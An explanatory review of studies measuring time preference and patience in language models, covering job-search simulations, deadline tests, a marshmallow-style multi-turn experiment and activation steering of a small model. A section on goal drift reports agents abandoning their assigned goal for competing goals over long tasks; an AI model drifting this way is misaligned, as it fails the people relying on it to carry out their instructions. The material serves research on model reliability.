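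Simple interest and hyperbolic discounting use the same formula. If $100 grows to 100 × (1 + *kt*) after *t* years, then a payment of *r* dollars in *t* years is worth *r* / (1 + *kt*) today. A model that mistakenly uses simple interest instead of compounding will therefore fit a hyperbola perfectly, whatever its time preferences. Enke and colleagues traced much of the hyperbolic pattern in people to similar mistakes. In *Utility Engineering*, however, the hyperbola fitted larger models better. Arithmetic mistakes explain that trend less well, since larger models are usually better at arithmetic. Larger models may instead have learned more about how people choose.

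In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's patience from its mistakes. They gave models many choices between money now and more money later, and calculated the annual interest rate each model seemed to require for waiting. They compared several delays because a single delay cannot show the shape of the discount curve.

With each result, Fish and colleagues also report a reliability score, which measures how consistent the model's choices are with one another, and a competency score, which measures how well the model does at a closely related task with one clear objective. They include the competency score because a model's mistakes don't reveal a preference if it cannot do the task. They tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025, and the vast majority of the recent ones scored highly on both. When they repeated the test on patience with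 36 variants of the prompt, the results hardly changed.

Changing what the prompt asks the model to value has a larger effect. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices under prompts that favoured the future and prompts that favoured the present, and called the difference the "manipulability" of a model's time orientation. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. Both models adjusted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

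These findings are compatible with those of Fish and colleagues. A model's default level of patience can stay the same when a prompt is reworded but change when the prompt calls for a different level. This flexibility is useful in an assistant that acts for different people, but it also means that a discount rate measured under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model behaves under another.

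### Patience in a job search

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, inferred models' patience from their choices in a simulated job search. Each day, an unemployed worker collects a benefit and receives one job offer. She can take the offered wage permanently or wait for a better one. The lowest wage she will accept indicates her patience, because waiting means giving up income now for the chance of more later.

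Suppose the benefit is 50 a day, and each offer is equally likely to be 100 or 200. Let *δ* be the weight the worker gives to tomorrow's income relative to today's, and leave aside any risk that she dies. Taking 100 for life is worth 100 / (1 − *δ*) to her. If she holds out for 200, her position is worth *R*, where:

*R = 50 + δ × [½ × 200 / (1 − δ) + ½ × R]*

She collects 50 today, and tomorrow she either gets the better job or is back where she started. The two options are equally good when *δ* is 0.5. If she takes the 100, she must count tomorrow for at most half as much as today.

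Cook and colleagues put many such offers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most had between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The larger models usually behaved as though they had a lowest acceptable wage, with occasional exceptions, while the smallest accepted almost any offer. For models whose choices fitted the theory, the average estimate of *δ* was between about 0.2 and 0.8. Even with a daily *δ* of 0.8, wages two weeks away would count for less than 5 per cent as much as wages today.

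I doubt these numbers measure impatience. The job-search prompt told the model to maximise lifetime income and gave the daily chance of dying. An agent that follows this instruction should discount later wages only for the risk of dying before it collects them, and should accept lower wages when that risk is higher. In the researchers' regressions, however, the risk made no significant difference to the lowest wage that seven of the eight models accepted. For the eighth, OLMo 2, the lowest accepted wage rose with the risk of death.

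Nearly all the models also sometimes accepted wages below the benefit, which no amount of impatience can justify. Versions of Phi 4 trained for reasoning did this more often than the ordinary version. The models were probably making mistakes about the value of waiting, and any mistake that leads to early acceptance appears as impatience in the estimate of *δ*.

The estimates also depended on the story. In another version, the model held an asset that paid a regular dividend and decided whether to sell it. The estimate of *δ* was 0.46 higher in the job search than in this version for Mistral Small 3.1, and 0.38 lower for Phi 4. Even for one model and one story, the estimates varied with the wages and benefits, usually with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. If the choices reflected a stable discount factor, changing the wages and benefits should not have changed it.

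### Deadlines and the order of the options

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these choices inside a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In one method, they ran the model on two prompts and copied some of its internal values from one run into the other. If copying a component's values changed the model's choice, that component had helped to produce that choice. This method and three others pointed to the same region, in the upper half of the network.

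The researchers then added a fixed pattern to the model's internal values in that region as it ran. At the most effective setting they report, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern moved the model towards short-term answers, and a slightly stronger setting made its writing worse. The experiment suggests that a leaning towards sooner or later rewards has an identifiable cause inside this model, but it does not show that the leaning is stable.

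The researchers gave language models a standard questionnaire and found discount rates (*k*) below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A payment of $100 in 30 days is worth about $87 today at a rate of 0.005 and about $72 at 0.013. These models therefore looked more patient than people, whereas those in the job search looked far less patient. The studies used different models, but the questions also differed. The questionnaire asked for choices between dated sums, while the job search required the model to work out the value of waiting.

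Asking models to reason before answering shifted their preferences in different directions. A model with 4 billion parameters became more present-biased, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

A second test checked whether models could account for a deadline. The researchers offered the models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts also gave a date when the outcome would be judged. If that date was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so a model with any sensible preference should have chosen it.

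Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment 47 to 53 per cent of the time. This near-even split came from the model following the position of the options, not from indifference between them. The size of the later payment made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the same model's preference stayed the same when the options were reordered, so its stability in the simpler test did not extend to the harder one.

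The researchers gave the test to 29 other models. Only commercial models near the frontier, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3, scored 95 to 100 per cent. The smaller Claude models seemed to succeed by using a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away. Position effects may therefore mainly affect weaker models, but researchers still have to check for them, as Cullen and colleagues did when they revised their early results.

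### Waiting for a second marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow at any time or wait and get two. The agents had 20 chances to choose. Saying "I eat the marshmallow" earned 1 point and ended the episode, while waiting every time earned 2.

The researchers ran 84,540 episodes with eight models. They varied whether an agent could see what others did, whether it had to question itself before deciding, and which character it played. An agent might play a child, an adult, an older person or nobody in particular, and it might crave marshmallows, like them or feel neutral about them.

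Agents gave in early in 14,025 episodes, or 16.6 per cent. Bogdanov and colleagues report a higher figure, 17.6 per cent, probably because they averaged over experimental conditions of different sizes. The rate differed greatly between models. The table counts only the early exits whose reasons the researchers could classify, which is nearly all of them. Its percentages are rough because they are calculated as if each model had an eighth of the episodes.

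| Model | Early exits | Rough share of its episodes | When it tended to give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 | 43% | in the first few steps |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 3,350 | 32% | early, depending on the condition |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,123 | 20% | at the start and near the end |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 | 13% | in the first few steps |
| Devstral Small | 1,183 | 11% | at the start and near the end |
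| Qwen3-235B | 934 | 9% | rarely, and mostly early |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 267 | 3% | rarely, at any point |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 0.1% | almost never |

Seeing what others did had no measurable effect on how often agents gave in. About 82.7 per cent of agents that could see others waited to the end, compared with 82.2 per cent of those that could not. Having to question themselves slightly raised agents' odds of giving in, by about 10 per cent at each step.

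The assigned character mattered far more. At any given step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing an older person. The odds for an agent with no stated feeling about marshmallows were about a quarter of those for an agent told that it craved them. When the researchers removed the characters, almost every agent waited.

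This changes what the headline rate means, because a model told to play a child who craves marshmallows is playing its part when it eats one. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that differences between characters may reflect objectives that the prompt created. Without characters to play, these models almost always waited, which suggests that they had little trouble with the task itself.

### Why agents stopped

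The researchers sorted the explanations that agents gave just before eating. Impulse or craving accounted for 37.4 per cent, and weighing costs and benefits for 34.4 per cent. Another 12.8 per cent were about self-control or what the agent ought to do, and 10.6 per cent were about fatigue. In the rest, agents cited other agents, misunderstood the rules or described a special opportunity.

The share of explanations citing craving fell from 42.6 per cent in the first six steps of the episode to 16 per cent in the last six, while the share citing fatigue rose to 19.7 per cent. Agents that could see others cited them in 5 per cent of explanations, even though seeing them did not change how often agents gave in. At least some of these explanations therefore seem to describe the situation without identifying what caused the choice.

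Explanations with more reasoning words, such as "because" and "however", were not more consistent. Bogdanov and colleagues found that 0.43 per cent of explanations with the fewest such words supported both waiting and eating, compared with 1.89 per cent of those with the most. The correlation was very weak, at 0.04, and the researchers looked only at agents that had given in.

Discounting also has trouble explaining the late exits. At the start, the agent must wait 20 steps to get 2 points. After 17 steps, it has only 3 more to wait, and eating is still worth 1 point. For an agent that discounts by delay, whether exponentially, hyperbolically or with beta-delta weights, waiting becomes more attractive as the episode goes on, so if it was worth waiting at the start, it still is near the end. In the cinema problem, the agent gives in because the great film becomes available only on the third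 Saturday. The single marshmallow is available throughout, so it should be most tempting at the first step.

A small amount of randomness could produce many of these exits, because even a slight chance of giving in at each step adds up over a long episode. Language models choose words partly by chance, and the researchers used a setting that allowed some variation. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of eating at each of 20 steps would give in at some point in about 18 per cent of episodes (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). A constant chance does not explain the differences between models, or why 6 per cent of agents gave in at the first opportunity.

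Another possibility is that the agents imitated human tiredness. Bogdanov and colleagues think that models have probably learned how people write about self-control, and that nothing in them gets depleted. An agent that imitates growing tiredness could stop late even though no discount curve would make it do so.

The experiment also never asked agents for a plan. An agent that eats at the first step may have preferred one marshmallow all along. Waiting for 17 steps and then eating is strange, but without a plan to compare with the behavior, it is hard to say whether the agent changed its preference, followed its character or made a mistake.

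### Goal drift on long tasks

In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied a related problem in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal at the start of a long task, then exposed them to competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually parts of words) in the hardest setting.

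The drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context became longer. An agent that has spent hours doing one thing may carry on because its context is full of examples of doing so. This is closer to forgetting the plan than to a person giving in to temptation, since the agent may never have ranked the new goal above the old one.

To tell whether an agent is dynamically inconsistent or has lost track of its original instructions, a researcher could stop it and ask what the instructions require and what it would now choose. If it describes the instructions correctly but would choose something else, it may be dynamically inconsistent. If it corrects itself as soon as the instructions come up, it had probably lost track of them. Both failures can do the same damage to someone relying on the agent, but a reminder should fix only the second.

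### Whether the answers express preferences

A preference should stay the same when a change doesn't affect the outcomes, and the evidence that language models' preferences do so is mixed. The models that Fish and colleagues tested largely kept their preferences when the prompts changed, and Chen and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that GPT models divided budgets very consistently, sometimes more so than people. But the order of the options determined Qwen3-4B's answers in the deadline test, and several models in the job search appeared more or less patient when the story changed.

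A model's preferences should also change when something relevant changes. A model fails this part of the standard if it accepts the same wages whatever its chance of dying, or the same ten-year payment whether or not the money will arrive in time. A model that answers simple questions about money consistently may still fail in this way on harder problems.

Models may also be repeating material from their training data. A well-known review of research on time preference includes the choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, along with the answers people tend to give. A model could reproduce the human pattern from such text, or avoid it because other text describes it as irrational. In early testing by Cook and colleagues, many models immediately identified the job search as a standard economic problem, so the researchers also presented it as a story about selling an asset.

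Changing the story did not show how much the models had recited. Cook and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge explains the job-search result, making most of the models more patient and two of them less patient, but they accept that there may be other explanations. For instance, the asset story might have prompted associations with trading, in which case neither version would show the models' patience independently of the story.

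If an agent that manages money reliably takes the earlier payment, a trader can exploit it equally well whether it is repeating what it has read about people or has a real preference for early payments. The cause matters for predicting the agent's other choices, because a recited answer may disappear when the problem no longer resembles the textbook, while a general disposition would carry over to choices about money, work and computing time.

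Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the same internal adjustment that changed a model's choices between options also made its open-ended writing more concerned with strategy or with urgent problems. This is some reason to think that the model has a general leaning towards the short or long term. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the leaning had little influence on its choices when the deadline mattered.

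So far, it seems best to treat a model's measured time preference as a fact about the model, the prompt and the task together. Designers who know that an agent with particular instructions takes early payments too often can still correct it, even if they cannot say what it prefers. But they cannot assume that a discount rate measured once will hold for the agent's later decisions.

### Asking again when the day comes

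None of these studies asks a model to choose between two dated payments and then offers the same payments again when the earlier one is due. Fish and colleagues list four earlier studies of time preference in language models and do not describe any of them as doing so. A test of this kind would be easy to run:

1. Tell the model that today is 1 March, and offer it $100 on 29 March or $105 on 5 April.
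2. In a new conversation, tell it that today is 29 March, and offer the same two payments.
3. Repeat the second step with a record of the model's first choice in the prompt.
4. Change the order of the options, and repeat each question many times.

Comparing the first two answers would show whether the model's ranking depends on the date, and comparing the second and third would show whether knowing its plan helps the model keep it. An agent that changed its mind when it had no record of its choice, but kept to that choice when it had the record, would act resolutely in practice, at least when it could see its plan.

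The repetitions matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it chooses the $105 in 80 per cent of conversations, whatever the date. Two answers will then differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32), even though its tendency has not changed. Researchers therefore need to compare how often it chooses each payment on each date. If the share choosing the $105 fell from 80 per cent in advance to 30 per cent on the day, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

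Money may be the wrong reward for testing dynamic inconsistency in a language model, because the model never receives it. Augenblick and colleagues found more inconsistency when people scheduled work than when they divided money, and an agent can also schedule real work. Researchers could have the agent divide a set of tedious tasks between two sessions, ask it again at the start of the first session, and let it carry out the revised plan. They could also offer beforehand to make the first plan binding, to test whether the agent predicts that its choice will change.

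The tested models are also older than those now in use. The long-episode experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues used mainly small or older models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4 is among the newest models in the deadline test. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.
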